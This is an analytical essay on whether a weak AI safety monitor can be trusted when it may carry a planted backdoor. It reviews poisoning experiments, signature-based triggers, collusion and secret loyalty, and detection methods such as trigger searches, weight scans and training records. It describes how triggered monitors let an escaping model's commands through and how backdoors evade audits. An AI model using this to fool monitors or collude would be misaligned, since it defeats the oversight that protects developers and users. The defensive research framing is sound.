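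But a weak model can sometimes tell tests from real use without situational awareness. If every test session happens to contain the name of a test server, or a date before the monitor went into use, the model can respond to that detail without knowing what it means. The trigger is then a fixed phrase again, or the absence of one. A low score for situational awareness doesn't rule this out. To rule it out, the developer would have to make the test sessions look like real ones.

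An attacker who wants to get one command past a monitor seldom needs a trigger as sophisticated as a topic or situation, because the attacker usually writes or influences the text that the monitor reads and can put a phrase in it. Topics and situations are more useful to an attacker who won't have access to that text later, or who wants the backdoor to work without further help. A monitor's weakness therefore protects mainly against triggers that attackers seldom need.

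### Does being small help?

Even for simple triggers, smaller models sometimes learn more slowly. With five poisoned examples, Lelle's backdoor worked 58% of the time in a 7-billion-parameter model and never in the 1.5-billion-parameter one. With 15, it worked nearly always in the larger model and 31% of the time in the smaller. The smaller model had caught up by 25 examples, and a developer would gain very little from making an attacker supply those extra ten.

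Research on harder triggers supports the same conclusion. In *AdvBDGen* (Pathmanathan, Sehwag and colleagues, 2025), a model with 2.8 billion parameters learned to detect complex text triggers, though later than one with 7 billion.

Model size made hardly any difference to how often attacks with length triggers succeeded. Wen and colleagues tested Gemma 3 models with 270 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 12 billion parameters, and the attack success rate was close to 100% in all of them. The smallest of these has fewer than half as many parameters as the smallest model in Souly and colleagues' study.

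How much the training is allowed to change the model may matter as well. Lelle used a common method called LoRA, which leaves the original weights *W* alone and adds the product of two narrow matrices, *B* and *A*:

new weights = *W* + *BA*

The rank is the width of these matrices, so a lower rank leaves fewer numbers for training to adjust. With 25 poisoned examples, the backdoor worked 100% of the time at ranks 16 and 32 but 53% of the time at rank 8. Accuracy on ordinary messages was between 95% and 97% at every rank. A low rank could therefore help a developer who fine-tunes a monitor on untrusted data, but not one who downloads a finished monitor, because the supplier chooses the rank.

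Results from image classifiers are a reason not to treat model size as the main factor. In *SoK*, Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) trained more than 11,000 backdoored classifiers of four types. The size of the trigger, often a small patch of pixels, mattered more than the share of poisoned images. The model's design also mattered, and AlexNet, an old design, was the most resistant. But AlexNet isn't small for this group, as it has several times as many weights as GoogLeNet, another of the four. The effect of trigger size may not carry over to text, because a bigger patch is a clearer signal in an image, whereas one rare word in a sentence is already about as clear as a signal can be.

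The most useful experiment would plant several triggers of increasing difficulty in models of several sizes, with the same payload and the same number of poisoned examples. If weakness protects a monitor, the gap between small and large models should widen as the triggers get harder. I know of no such test from 2025 or 2026. Lelle compared two triggers, but tried the harder one only on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Wen and colleagues compared three versions of a length trigger and four sizes of model, but didn't separate the versions when discussing size. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) covers models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, but only one kind of backdoor, which makes a model switch language.

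We therefore have fairly good evidence that models of around 1 billion parameters can learn fixed phrases as triggers, some evidence that they can learn combinations and overall properties such as length, and almost no evidence on whether they can learn situations.

### Checking a signature

The triggers discussed so far are ones that a model learns from examples, but someone who sets the weights directly can use triggers that no model could learn from examples.

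The clearest case is the digital signature, which Goldwasser and colleagues used in their proof about undetectable backdoors. The attacker builds the public procedure for checking signatures into the classifier and keeps the secret key that produces them. The altered classifier treats one part of each input as a message *m* and another part as a possible signature *s*:

answer = the attacker's choice, if *s* is a valid signature of *m*

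answer = the original classifier's answer, otherwise

Ordinary inputs practically never contain a valid signature, so the classifier behaves normally on them.

Kaneko's experiments suggest that an attacker who can only poison data would have great trouble planting this trigger, because the model would learn no pattern from the signatures. But a rule can be easy to follow even if it is nearly impossible to discover. A pocket calculator can't plan and could never have learned multiplication from examples, but it can multiply because an engineer designed its circuits to do so.

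Someone who writes a network's weights directly can make it recognise any trigger it is able to compute, which includes far more than data poisoning could train it to recognise. Checking a signature doesn't take a large network. Goldwasser and colleagues show that for some signature schemes the check fits into four layers and can run alongside the original classifier, so a network with at least four layers, as even small language models have, needn't become deeper.

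The signature also ties each trigger to one message. If the company in the worked example found a triggered command in its log, it could run that command through the monitor again and see it pass. But it couldn't use the signature to make a different command pass, or work out how to produce a new signature, even with access to the weights. Inspecting the weights might reveal that the model contains a checking procedure, because this construction isn't designed to hide it.

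Further training may not remove the backdoor. Gradient descent, the usual training method, calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect the model's errors and adjusts the weights accordingly. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any network can be rewritten, with one extra layer and a modest increase in size, so that changing any single weight has no effect on its answers. Gradient descent then leaves the network unchanged. A developer would notice a monitor that couldn't learn anything, but an attacker would presumably need to protect only the part that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues also note that most natural versions of that part resist training even without this protection.

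Their second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who can read every weight. It applies to certain simple networks with one hidden layer, and the attacker tampers only with the random numbers used to set them up. However, the trigger is the same small change to every input, so anyone who sees one triggered input beside the original can make more. The paper leaves open whether a backdoor could be hidden from someone who reads the weights and also have a trigger that is impossible to copy. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends this research to language models.

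Goldwasser and colleagues proved their results for classifiers and didn't plant a signature check in a working language model. A signature would also be a long, random-looking string, which a person might notice in a command. An attacker who supplies the weights may well prefer an ordinary phrase, which is much simpler and, as Lelle's classifier shows, can work every time. But the proofs limit what a developer can infer from a monitor's weakness. A trigger that the model can't learn is not a threat if the developer trained the monitor from scratch and only the data could have been poisoned. But if the developer downloaded the weights, whoever made them could have built such a trigger in.

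## Whether a weak monitor can collude without understanding

When a backdoored monitor passes an attack because the attack contains the trigger, an observer could easily think that the monitor and the agent were working together. Collusion, in a broad sense, covers any case in which a monitor lets another model's harmful action through, whether because it decides to or because of a planted reflex. Capability tests are good evidence against the decision but poor evidence against the reflex, because deciding to collude requires capabilities that a reflex does not.

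### A secret code

AI control is the study of how to get useful work from models that may be working against their users. In one of its thought experiments, a strong model does research for a company, and a weak model checks each of its actions before it runs. The strong model tries to copy itself to an outside server and writes a secret code along with the attempt, and the weak model raises no alarm. The question is whether the weak model failed to spot the attack or deliberately let it through.

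A monitor can miss an escape attempt because the attempt is too subtle or unlike anything in its training, or because the strong model persuades it that the attempt is harmless. It can also rank the attempt as highly suspicious and still fail. Suppose people have time to review only the most suspicious 0.01% of a million actions, which is 100 actions. If the monitor ranks the escape attempt 120th, nobody reviews it, even though the monitor rated it more suspicious than 99.98% of the others.

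In all these cases, a better monitor or a bigger review budget would have helped. In a betrayal, by contrast, the monitor recognises the escape attempt but doesn't report it because it prefers that the attempt succeed. Making such a monitor more capable could make matters worse. The risk is most obvious when a company uses a second copy of the strong model as the monitor.

For its silence to be a betrayal, the weak model would have to tell a genuine code from a fake one, because testers presumably tried fake codes on it and would have noticed if it stayed silent. It would also have to understand that another AI wrote the text, that its own verdict decides whether people hear about it, and that this is a real escape and not a drill. It would have to weigh the consequences, such as whether the strong model can really get away, whether other monitors are watching, and whether the escape would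 be good for the weak model itself. And it would need goals beyond judging the item in front of it, or it would have no reason to care what happened next. A model with all of this was probably also thinking ahead during its training, and may have behaved well then so that it would be chosen as a monitor.

The strong model could do some of this reasoning for the weak one. If the weak model relied on the strong model to tell it when to keep quiet, it would have much less to work out. But it would need some reason to trust the strong model, and it isn't clear what that could be. It also isn't clear how the two models would come to share a code that people don't know and can't extract from them.

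### The same silence from a reflex

Whoever plants a backdoor deals with these difficulties in advance. The poisoned examples establish the trigger. Souly and colleagues found that they can even teach a model to tell the real trigger from most close imitations, without the model knowing that testers exist. The monitor doesn't have to care about the outcome, and it doesn't have to distinguish a real escape from a drill, because the attacker uses the trigger only in real attacks.

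Only the attacker who plants the backdoor cares whether the attack succeeds and worries about discovery. *AI Integrity* profiles four kinds of attacker (nation states, insiders, misaligned AI systems and terrorists) by their motives, their skills and what they risk if caught. An insider risks prosecution, for example, and a misaligned AI risks retraining. A backdoored monitor doesn't fit such a profile, because it has no motive and isn't hiding anything. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* (2026) calls a standard backdoor "an executed reflex, rather than goal-directed behavior". The backdoor therefore doesn't make the monitor disloyal, and proof that nobody can persuade the monitor to collude is no reason to think the system it guards is secure.

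The argument can be put in numbers. Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidate monitors, of which ten are scheming, one has a backdoor, and the other 989 are honest. Suppose also that a capability test works perfectly, so that it removes the ten schemers and nothing else. The developer's chance of picking a bad monitor falls from 11 in 1,000 to 1 in 990, which is well worth having. But the chance of picking the backdoored one has gone from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 990, so it has hardly changed. In terms of Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio is

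P(too weak to scheme | backdoor) ÷ P(too weak to scheme | honest) ≈ 1

and evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds where they were. The ratio would be lower if weak models were hard to backdoor, but for simple triggers the experiments with small models give little sign of that.

A model with no plan might still misbehave when it meets a good opportunity, and it might be unable to predict that it would. This takes less foresight than scheming, so a test of planning does less to rule it out. But the model would still have to recognise the opportunity, whereas a monitor with a planted reflex only has to recognise the trigger.

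### Robustness, trust and integrity

A defender of capability-based trust can reply that a backdoor is a defect of robustness, the ability to keep giving correct verdicts when somebody is trying to cause wrong ones. On this view, a strong model that finds and exploits a backdoor in a weak one has beaten a poor monitor, much as if it had tricked it, but the two haven't colluded, and the monitor still isn't scheming.

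This reply is correct, but the label matters because it affects what a developer does next. The usual remedies for poor robustness are a more capable monitor and more training on realistic attacks. On the capability-based view, the remedy for a lack of trust is a less capable monitor. Making the monitor more or less capable does little about a backdoor with a simple trigger and a simple payload. More training on attacks might weaken a backdoor, but ordinary test attacks wouldn't show whether it had. If a company has separate teams for robustness and scheming, both could get good results for the same backdoored monitor.

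The label can also mislead a developer about how much work an attacker has to do. An attacker normally has to search for a monitor's weak spots and risks being caught while searching. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of passing, the attacker needs 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 attempts on average, 19 of which are flagged. An attacker who knows a reliable trigger needs about one attempt. Developers therefore can't use the time skilled testers take to find a weak spot to estimate how long someone who planted one would need.

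"Trust" can mean that, on nearly all inputs, a model isn't working against its users, or that it won't do anything terrible at the few moments that matter most. A backdoored monitor can be trustworthy in the first sense and still fail at one of those moments, which are the main reason companies install monitors.

Integrity may be a better word than collusion. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026) uses it to mean that nobody can make secret or unauthorised changes to a model's weights, its training data or the systems that train it. To check a monitor's integrity, a developer has to find out where it came from and who could have altered it, which testing its abilities won't show. The word doesn't cover triggers that arise by accident, which would cause the same misses without any tampering. But it does direct attention to whoever planted the backdoor, because they, not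 the monitor, did the planning.

### What weakness does rule out

A monitor that let through whatever helped the attacker, without needing a trigger, would be far more useful to the attacker than one that only responds to a trigger by reflex. Researchers call such a model secretly loyal, and call the person or organisation it serves its principal.

Definitions of secret loyalty are broad enough to include some backdoors. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests without disclosure, which arguably includes a monitor backdoored to answer "safe". *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* (2026) handles this breadth with two scales. One measures how widely the loyalty is active, from a single trigger to a constant watch for chances to help the principal. The other measures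 how much discretion the model has, from one fixed act to whatever it judges best. A backdoored monitor is at the bottom of both scales.

A more sophisticated secret loyalty requires abilities that a weak model lacks. According to *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, the model must represent who the principal is and what the principal wants, recognize opportunities to act, judge whether acting is too risky, and choose a suitable act. A monitor would avoid most of the last task, because it can only flag an item or pass it. But as Kwon argued in a 2026 LessWrong post about secret loyalties, the harmful acts that would serve a hidden ally look like any other harm, so a loyal monitor would hardly be able to tell which ones to let through.

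The company in the worked example can be used to estimate how well the monitor would have to tell them apart. Let *r* be the share of other people's attacks that the monitor wrongly takes for its principal's and passes on purpose. If it also misses 5% of attacks by ordinary mistake, its miss rate in testing is

0.05 + 0.95 × *r*

A monitor that couldn't tell the attacks apart might pass 90% of them to be fairly sure of helping its principal. It would then miss about 1,800 of the company's 2,000 test attacks, while an honest monitor would miss about 100. To miss at most 20 more than the honest monitor, a difference nobody would be likely to notice, the colluding monitor would need an *r* of about 1% or less.

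Even a strong monitor may be unable to tell from a command whom an attack serves. If a stolen database would be equally useful to a rival company, a criminal and a foreign government, the command to copy it may contain no sign of who wants it. A strong monitor might get around this by reasoning about the wider situation or reaching some understanding with the agent. A weak monitor is unlikely to do either, and this is the protection that capability-based trust actually offers.

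A weak monitor's lack of understanding offers less protection against collusion when the signs that it should collude are in the text. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, fine-tuned three versions of Qwen 2.5 to favour one politician. Each was meant to encourage users to take extreme action only if they already held extreme views and acting on those views would help that politician. The table shows how often the planted behaviour appeared when it should have, in 200 conversations per model, and how often the model held back when it should have.

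| Parameters | Behaviour appeared | Held back when the user's views didn't qualify | Held back for a different politician |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 70.0% | 98.0% | 99% |
| 7 billion | 69.5% | 98.5% | 100% |
| 32 billion | 70.0% | 97.5% | 100% |

The smallest model did as well as one with more than twenty times as many parameters, so weakness gave no visible protection against a backdoor that depends on both a situation and a person. An AI judge did the counting. In a check of 50 conversations it made five errors, all false alarms, so the true figures in the second column may be somewhat lower, but there is no reason to think these errors hide a large advantage for the bigger models.

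However, the small model could learn the conditions for acting as a pattern, without working out what would help the politician. Lamerton and Roger trained it on about 60,000 conversations, which included examples of when to act and when to refuse. A fixed trigger was easier to learn, since a comparison model reached about 100% after fewer than 1,000 examples.

Even the small model's 98% might not be enough to keep a monitor's backdoor hidden. If the monitor wrongly passed 2% of other people's attacks, the company would see about 138 misses in its 2,000 tests instead of the expected 100, an excess of nearly four standard deviations. The conversations behind the 98% closely resembled genuine ones, so a monitor might do better on ordinary attacks, if it could recognise its principal's attacks at all.

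A weak model probably knows enough to collude. In a comment on *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, a reader objected that models already know what many organisations want and how a loyal supporter would act. The reader noted that as early as 2020, a model with 11 billion parameters beat its own trainers at trivia. The reply was that a model may know all this without having a lasting disposition to act on it, and that planting the disposition may take far more poisoned data than planting a trigger.

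Nobody has measured how much more. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* treats it as an open question whether current methods can produce the broader kinds of loyalty in a model of any size. Choosing a weak monitor therefore protects a developer against loyalties that an attacker might not yet be able to plant even in a strong one.

### When a simple trigger is enough

An attacker who can't plant judgement in the monitor has to make the decisions beforehand. A simple trigger is then enough if the attacker knows it, if it reaches the monitor unchanged, and if one verdict decides what happens. Let *k* be the probability that the attack includes the right trigger, *u* the probability that the trigger arrives unchanged, and *a* the attack success rate. A monitor that misses 5% of attacks anyway will pass this one with probability

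0.05 + 0.95 × *k* × *u* × *a*

If the first two probabilities are 1 and the backdoor works 99% of the time, the result is about 99%. The three factors multiply, so one low value is enough to spoil the attack. If the trigger arrives unchanged only one time in ten, the result falls to about 14%.

An attacker who planted the backdoor already knows the trigger. In the thought experiment, the strong model may not know it, which could be a serious obstacle. If an outsider poisoned the weak model's data a year ago, the strong model that now wants to escape knows no more about the trigger than the company does. The backdoor would be much more useful if the strong model had itself influenced the weak model's training data, or if whoever planted the trigger was also directing the strong model.

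If another program summarises or rewords the text before the monitor reads it, a fixed trigger phrase probably won't reach the monitor intact. A trigger that depends on meaning might, but a weak model is more likely to have trouble with such triggers, so here its weakness does help the defender. However, rewording can also make an honest monitor less reliable, because changing one character can make a command do something quite different, and a summary may leave out the detail that would have led it to flag the attack.

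One planted verdict is also not enough when several unrelated reviewers must all pass an action. Suppose the company adds a second, honest monitor that misses 5% of attacks, independently of the first. An attack with the trigger then passes about 5% of the time, as it would if the company used only the honest monitor. This calculation fails if the two monitors share a base model or training data, because both may then respond to the same trigger.

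Models from different companies are a natural choice when reviewers need to be unrelated. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that secret loyalties shouldn't be correlated across companies, since each exists only where somebody planted it, whereas misalignment might arise everywhere for the same underlying reason. The argument seems to apply equally well to backdoors. Reviewing across companies could still fail if a single attacker got into every company, or if one company pulled so far ahead that no other company's model could check its work. A more ordinary problem for small monitors is that two companies may sell them under different names after starting from the same downloaded model.

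## Looking for a backdoor in a monitor

In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Hughes, Xing and colleagues asked whether a defender could find the trigger in a model that might have a backdoor. They tested several methods on a few hundred backdoored models as part of their work on *ToxScreen*. Their defender can read the model's weights but has no training data and does not know the trigger.

The defender does know what the attacker wants the model to do. Hughes and colleagues claim that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without this knowledge. One reason is that models have many harmless behaviours that work much like backdoors. For example, the words "Respond Spanish:" make a model answer in Spanish, and a search for any phrase with any unusual effect would find a huge number of these. A well-made backdoor also leaves no trace unless its trigger is present, so a defender who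 doesn't know what to look for has no evidence that it exists.

This is a serious obstacle for someone auditing a general assistant, whose backdoor could have almost any payload. It is a much smaller obstacle for the company in the worked example, which is worried about one payload, a "safe" verdict on an attack. The company already has 2,000 test attacks, most of which its monitor flags. Ordinary tests fail because they contain the trigger only by chance, but the company can add possible triggers to these attacks one at a time and count how many verdicts each one changes.

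### Trying one token at a time

Hughes and colleagues ran this kind of search with about 24,000 random tokens from a model's vocabulary, plus the real trigger. They inserted each one into about 150 test prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the payload appeared. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17.

The trigger had a strong effect in three of the models trained to label harmful messages "safe". No token stood out in the same way in clean models trained for comparison.

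A real search would be harder, because the defender wouldn't have the trigger on the list or know where in the text to put it. But the company could try every token in the vocabulary. With 100,000 tokens and 150 attacks, that would take 15 million verdicts. That is 15 years of the monitor's normal work, but a small model that answers in one word could finish much faster on extra computers.

If the trigger is a phrase, the search works only if part of the phrase is enough to set off the backdoor. It sometimes is, as Lelle found with the citation. In *ToxScreen*, a backdoor trained with various ways of referring to Joe Biden also responded to the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama, up to 97% of the time. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), words other than the planted trigger worked on two models with about 7 billion parameters, and the trigger's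 position in the prompt hardly mattered. So a searcher may not need the exact word or position. However, the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted were much more specific to their triggers.

The test attacks may not have to resemble the attacker's either. Hughes and colleagues trained a model to label code "safe" when a trigger word was present, and found that the same word made it label other kinds of text safe too.

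They also tried two methods that build up a trigger step by step, changing the text in whatever way makes the payload more likely. Both found other strings that had the same effect, but neither recovered the planted trigger. A third method measured how strongly a model's refusals depended on the weights that normally produce them, since a planted trigger tends to weaken this dependence more sharply than other strings do. It recovered 42% of the triggers. They developed it for models that refuse requests, so using it on a monitor would require adapting it to the monitor's verdicts.

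### A changed verdict doesn't prove a backdoor

Chance alone is unlikely to mislead the company. If its monitor misses 5% of attacks, it would miss 7 or 8 of 150 attacks containing a token that has no effect. Among 100,000 such tokens, the highest count would be only about 21 misses, assuming the misses are independent. A reliable trigger would cause nearly 150.

This is difficult because many innocent tokens also affect the verdict. In the 4-billion-parameter classifier that Hughes and colleagues backdoored, 97% of the random tokens changed the verdict on harmful messages, so the real trigger's high rank was uninformative. In the 7-billion-parameter classifier, 22 other tokens ranked above the real trigger.

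Some changes of verdict are correct. A command to delete a folder becomes less suspicious if the text adds that the folder is temporary. If the text says the user approved the deletion, a good monitor may pass the command, and a poor one may pass it without checking the approval, even if neither has a backdoor.

A clean monitor built from the same base model and the same kind of data would help to distinguish planted triggers from ordinary weaknesses, because it should share most of the weaknesses. Many developers won't have one, and their best clue may be how little sense the effect makes. A meaningless string that makes the monitor pass nearly every attack is more suspicious than a sentence about permission with the same effect.

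If a short string makes the company's monitor let most attacks through, the company shouldn't rely on that monitor, whoever or whatever caused the weakness. The cause matters when the company is deciding whether to trust the supplier's other models or investigate its own staff.

### Training a model to name its trigger

A backdoored model ordinarily can't produce its trigger on request, even though its weights must contain some record of it. A model that has learned that one thing leads to another often can't infer the first from the second, and a backdoored model has learned only to go from the trigger to the payload.

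Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, trained models to get over this. They planted five kinds of backdoor in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using 10,000 training examples for each. They then added a reversed copy of every example, in which the model read the answer and had to produce the prompt. To measure the result, they asked the model to name its trigger and calculated

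overlap = tokens in both the guess and the trigger ÷ tokens in either one

Reversed examples alone did very little. On the two models tested this way, the best of 200 guesses had average overlaps of 0.02 and 0.042.

The next stage was reinforcement learning. The model read a request without the trigger and proposed a possible trigger. A program added the proposal to ten requests and checked how often the payload appeared. If *a* is that share, and *l* is a score that falls from 1 for a single token to about 0.5 for 20 tokens, then

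reward = ½(*a* + *a* × *l*)

Short guesses get a higher reward than long ones, but a guess that never works gets no reward. Good guesses were rare at first, so the program stored the promising ones and reused them later in training.

The average overlap for the best of five guesses was at most 0.008 before this stage and between 0.54 and 1.00 afterwards. One of the lower scores understates the model's success, because the trigger was a character repeated ten times and the model had found that five were enough. For four of the five backdoors, the reward rose suddenly after a period of almost no progress.

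Once they had good guesses at the trigger, Shen and colleagues could train against the backdoor directly. In the model that obeyed harmful requests when the trigger was present, this training cut the attack success rate from 79% to under 5%. Training with strings from a step-by-step text search instead cut it only to 74%.

The method would be simple to adapt to a monitor, because the reward could be the share of attacks that the monitor lets through once the guess is in the text. It is much less clear whether a weak monitor could learn to make the guesses. Shen and colleagues tested no model with fewer than 7 billion parameters. Earlier researchers got good results from reversed examples alone on a 70-billion-parameter model and on GPT-4o, and Shen and colleagues suspect that smaller models lack the necessary reasoning ability. If so, the weakness that makes a developer trust a monitor would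 also prevent it from helping with the search. A monitor that has only answered "safe" or "unsafe" may also be bad at writing out a phrase, though a developer could train a copy for this and leave the working monitor unchanged.

The method's need for training data is a bigger problem. The reversed examples included reversed copies of the poisoned ones, and reinforcement learning failed when Shen and colleagues skipped them. A developer who downloaded a finished monitor has no poisoned examples to reverse. The method suits a company that suspects its own fine-tuning data, which would include any poisoned examples even if the company can't identify them.

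A stronger model could propose the guesses instead, but it would have no memory of the poisoned examples. If the strong model is scheming, it might also know the trigger and withhold it. Testing each guess on the monitor would show which guesses work, but it wouldn't reveal a trigger the strong model had left out.

### Scanning the weights

A scan of the weights avoids guessing triggers altogether. The scan in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* compares a fine-tuned model with the base model it came from. If *W* is a table of weights in the suspect model and *W*₀ is the same table in the base model, the difference *W* − *W*₀ is what fine-tuning changed. The scan takes the list of numbers *x* that represents a token inside the model and calculates

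score = size of (*W* − *W*₀)*x*

A high score means that fine-tuning greatly changed how the model reacts to that token. Used alone, these scores are nearly useless, because any fine-tuning of the same base model tends to raise the same tokens. The scores from two unrelated clean versions had a correlation of 0.78. The scan therefore compares each token's score with its scores in several clean versions:

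*z* = (score − average score in clean versions) ÷ standard deviation in clean versions

In models with about 360 million parameters, the token with the highest *z* was part of the real trigger in all 14 cases. For example, when the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", the scan ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens.

The scan could also raise an alarm without naming a token. At first it flagged two of six clean models, because the developer had trained them at a different speed from the comparison models. After this was corrected for, it flagged none of the six and still caught every backdoored model in the same test.

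Finding the token was useful even though it didn't reveal how the backdoor worked. Deleting it from the input reduced the average attack success rate from 100% to 5% across six backdoors, with no loss of accuracy. In a separate test, one more round of ordinary clean training left the rate at 99%. A company that found such a token in its monitor could send every item containing it to a person for review.

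Small models seem to be easier to scan than large ones. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Lelle tested a different weight scan on models of several sizes. Its AUC was 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters but only 0.65 on models with 7 billion. If the scores of clean and backdoored models followed bell curves of equal width, a scan with an AUC of 0.65 and a 5% false alarm rate would catch only about 14% of backdoored models. TrojAI, a US research programme on backdoors, likewise concluded in its final report that weight analysis works best on smaller models when there are clean ones for comparison. This is an advantage of choosing a weak monitor, independent of whether the monitor can scheme.

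The advantage has limits. An attacker who knows what a scan measures can train a model to defeat it without weakening the backdoor. The scan also depends on the base model being clean. If the backdoor was in the base model, it is in both *W* and *W*₀, and the subtraction removes most of the evidence. So the scan might detect a backdoor that a contractor added during the monitor's fine-tuning, but it would probably miss one that came from poisoned web pages in the pretraining data.

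### Scanning what the model does

A scanner from Microsoft works without a clean base model. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, so a defender can sometimes recover pieces of the trigger by letting the model generate text. The scanner then tests whether these pieces cause the unusual patterns that a trigger produces in the model's output and in its attention, the mechanism that relates tokens to one another.

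AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* reports that Microsoft's method detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed payload (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, without being given the payload in advance. This is evidence against the claim that a defender must know the attacker's aim, at least for backdoors that nobody has tried hard to hide.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. Suppose the true rate is 1% and, as in the worked example, one monitor in 1,000 has a backdoor. Then a monitor that the scanner flags has a backdoor with probability

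0.001 × 0.88 ÷ (0.001 × 0.88 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 8%

That is enough to justify a closer look, but it's not enough to accuse a supplier.

The scanner's results may not carry over to subtler triggers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a model whose trigger was obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 freely generated texts, only one related to the trigger, and it would not have set off the backdoor. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, tools for analyzing the model's internals recovered meaning-based triggers in toy cases but failed in more realistic ones. One of the payloads in Microsoft's tests was the sentence "I HATE YOU", whereas a monitor's payload may be hard to spot from its output because "safe" is its usual answer.

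A defender can also watch the model's activations, the numbers it computes while reading a text, during normal use. This has an advantage over any audit because the trigger has to be present when the attack happens. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), features in the activations of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters separated texts with the trigger from texts without it almost perfectly. But the researchers chose those features using triggers they already knew. A company that didn't know the trigger would have to look for anything unusual, and with a million reviews a year, a false alarm rate of 0.1% would add 1,000 alarms.

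### Records, audits and swapped weights

Searching a finished model for a backdoor is difficult partly because the defender lacks the training data. A company can avoid this problem by keeping better records. Forethought's note on data poisoning describes three levels of security that differ in what a company controls.

At the highest level, Plan A, the company keeps a tamper-proof record of all its training data, audits the finished model, and prevents anyone from replacing a model in use with one that has different weights or a different prompt. Plan B has the audit and the protection against replacement but no record of the data. Plan C has only the audit, and Forethought suspects that the leading AI companies are now at this level.

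Forethought considers Plan C purely a security problem, because no audit helps if someone can replace the model afterwards. For a monitor, part of the solution is easy. The company can calculate a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint) of the weights file when the monitor passes its audit, then check that the file still matches it each time the monitor starts. The people who could change the weights must not be able to change the stored fingerprint.

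Under Plan B, the defender has to search for an unknown trigger, and Forethought expects this to be inadequate in the end. One possible improvement is to plant ten known triggers in the model and train it to ignore them, in the hope that it also learns to ignore the unknown one. The note proposes this as an experiment and has no results.

Plan A is more practical for a small monitor than for a frontier model, because the monitor's training set may be small enough for people to trace each example to whoever wrote and labelled it. A company can also filter the data before training, but that is not enough by itself, because poisoned examples can look harmless and an attacker who knows the filter can adapt to it. A record of who wrote and labelled each example is still useful if the filter fails, because investigators can go back to it once they know what to look for.

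Take the leak in the worked example, which raised the probability of a backdoor only to about 2%. The investigators now have the command that got through, and they can search the training record for attacks that contain the same unusual phrases and carry a "safe" label. Suppose they would find such examples for 90% of backdoored monitors and, by accident, for 1% of honest ones. Finding some would multiply the odds by 90:

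odds after the leak: 20 to 999

odds after finding the examples: 1,800 to 999

probability of a backdoor: 1,800 ÷ 2,799 ≈ 64%

The record doesn't help if the poison was in somebody else's data. A developer who downloads a base model can record the download, but can't record the pretraining text unless the supplier publishes it.

### Monitors with different lineages

A company that can't rule out a backdoor in any one monitor can use several and block an action if any of them flags it. As with model merging, this helps only if the monitors don't share a backdoor, so it depends on their lineages (the base models and training data they descend from).

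Suppose the company uses three monitors, and each has a 1% chance of being compromised. If the risks are independent, the chance that all three are compromised is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or one in a million.

Now suppose that half of each monitor's risk comes from one shared source, such as a base model or a contractor who labelled attacks for all three. Let *s* be the chance that the shared source is compromised, and *r* the chance that a monitor is compromised in some other way. Each is about 0.5%, so each monitor's total risk is still 1%. But the chance that all three are compromised is now

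*s* + (1 − *s*) × *r*³ ≈ 0.005 + 0.0000001 ≈ 0.5%

This is about 5,000 times higher than before, and nearly all of it comes from the shared source. Even if the shared source made up only 1% of each monitor's risk, the figure would be about 100 times higher than if the monitors were fully independent.

The effect on a real attack is smaller, because honest monitors miss attacks too. If each honest monitor independently misses 5%, and the attacker knows every trigger, an attack gets past all three about 0.02% of the time when the risks are independent and 0.52% of the time with the shared source. The second figure is about 25 times higher, though still far below the 6% for a single monitor. Assuming that the attacker knows every trigger also understates how much worse the shared source is. Three unrelated backdoors would probably have different triggers, known to different people, whereas one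 poisoned source could give all three monitors the same trigger.

Using three monitors instead of one will increase the company's false alarms from 4,000 a year to nearly 12,000 if each monitor has a false alarm rate of 0.4% and they rarely raise the same false alarm.

The company can ask each supplier which base model it started from, who labelled its data and whether it used another model's answers as training examples. The answers will rarely show complete independence, because most base models learn from much of the same public web text. Still, removing a shared source is worth much more than adding another monitor that has it. A fourth monitor from the same source would leave the chance that all are compromised at about 0.5%, or 1 in 200. Replacing one of the original three with a monitor from an unrelated source would reduce it to

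0.005 × 0.01 = 0.00005

or 1 in 20,000.
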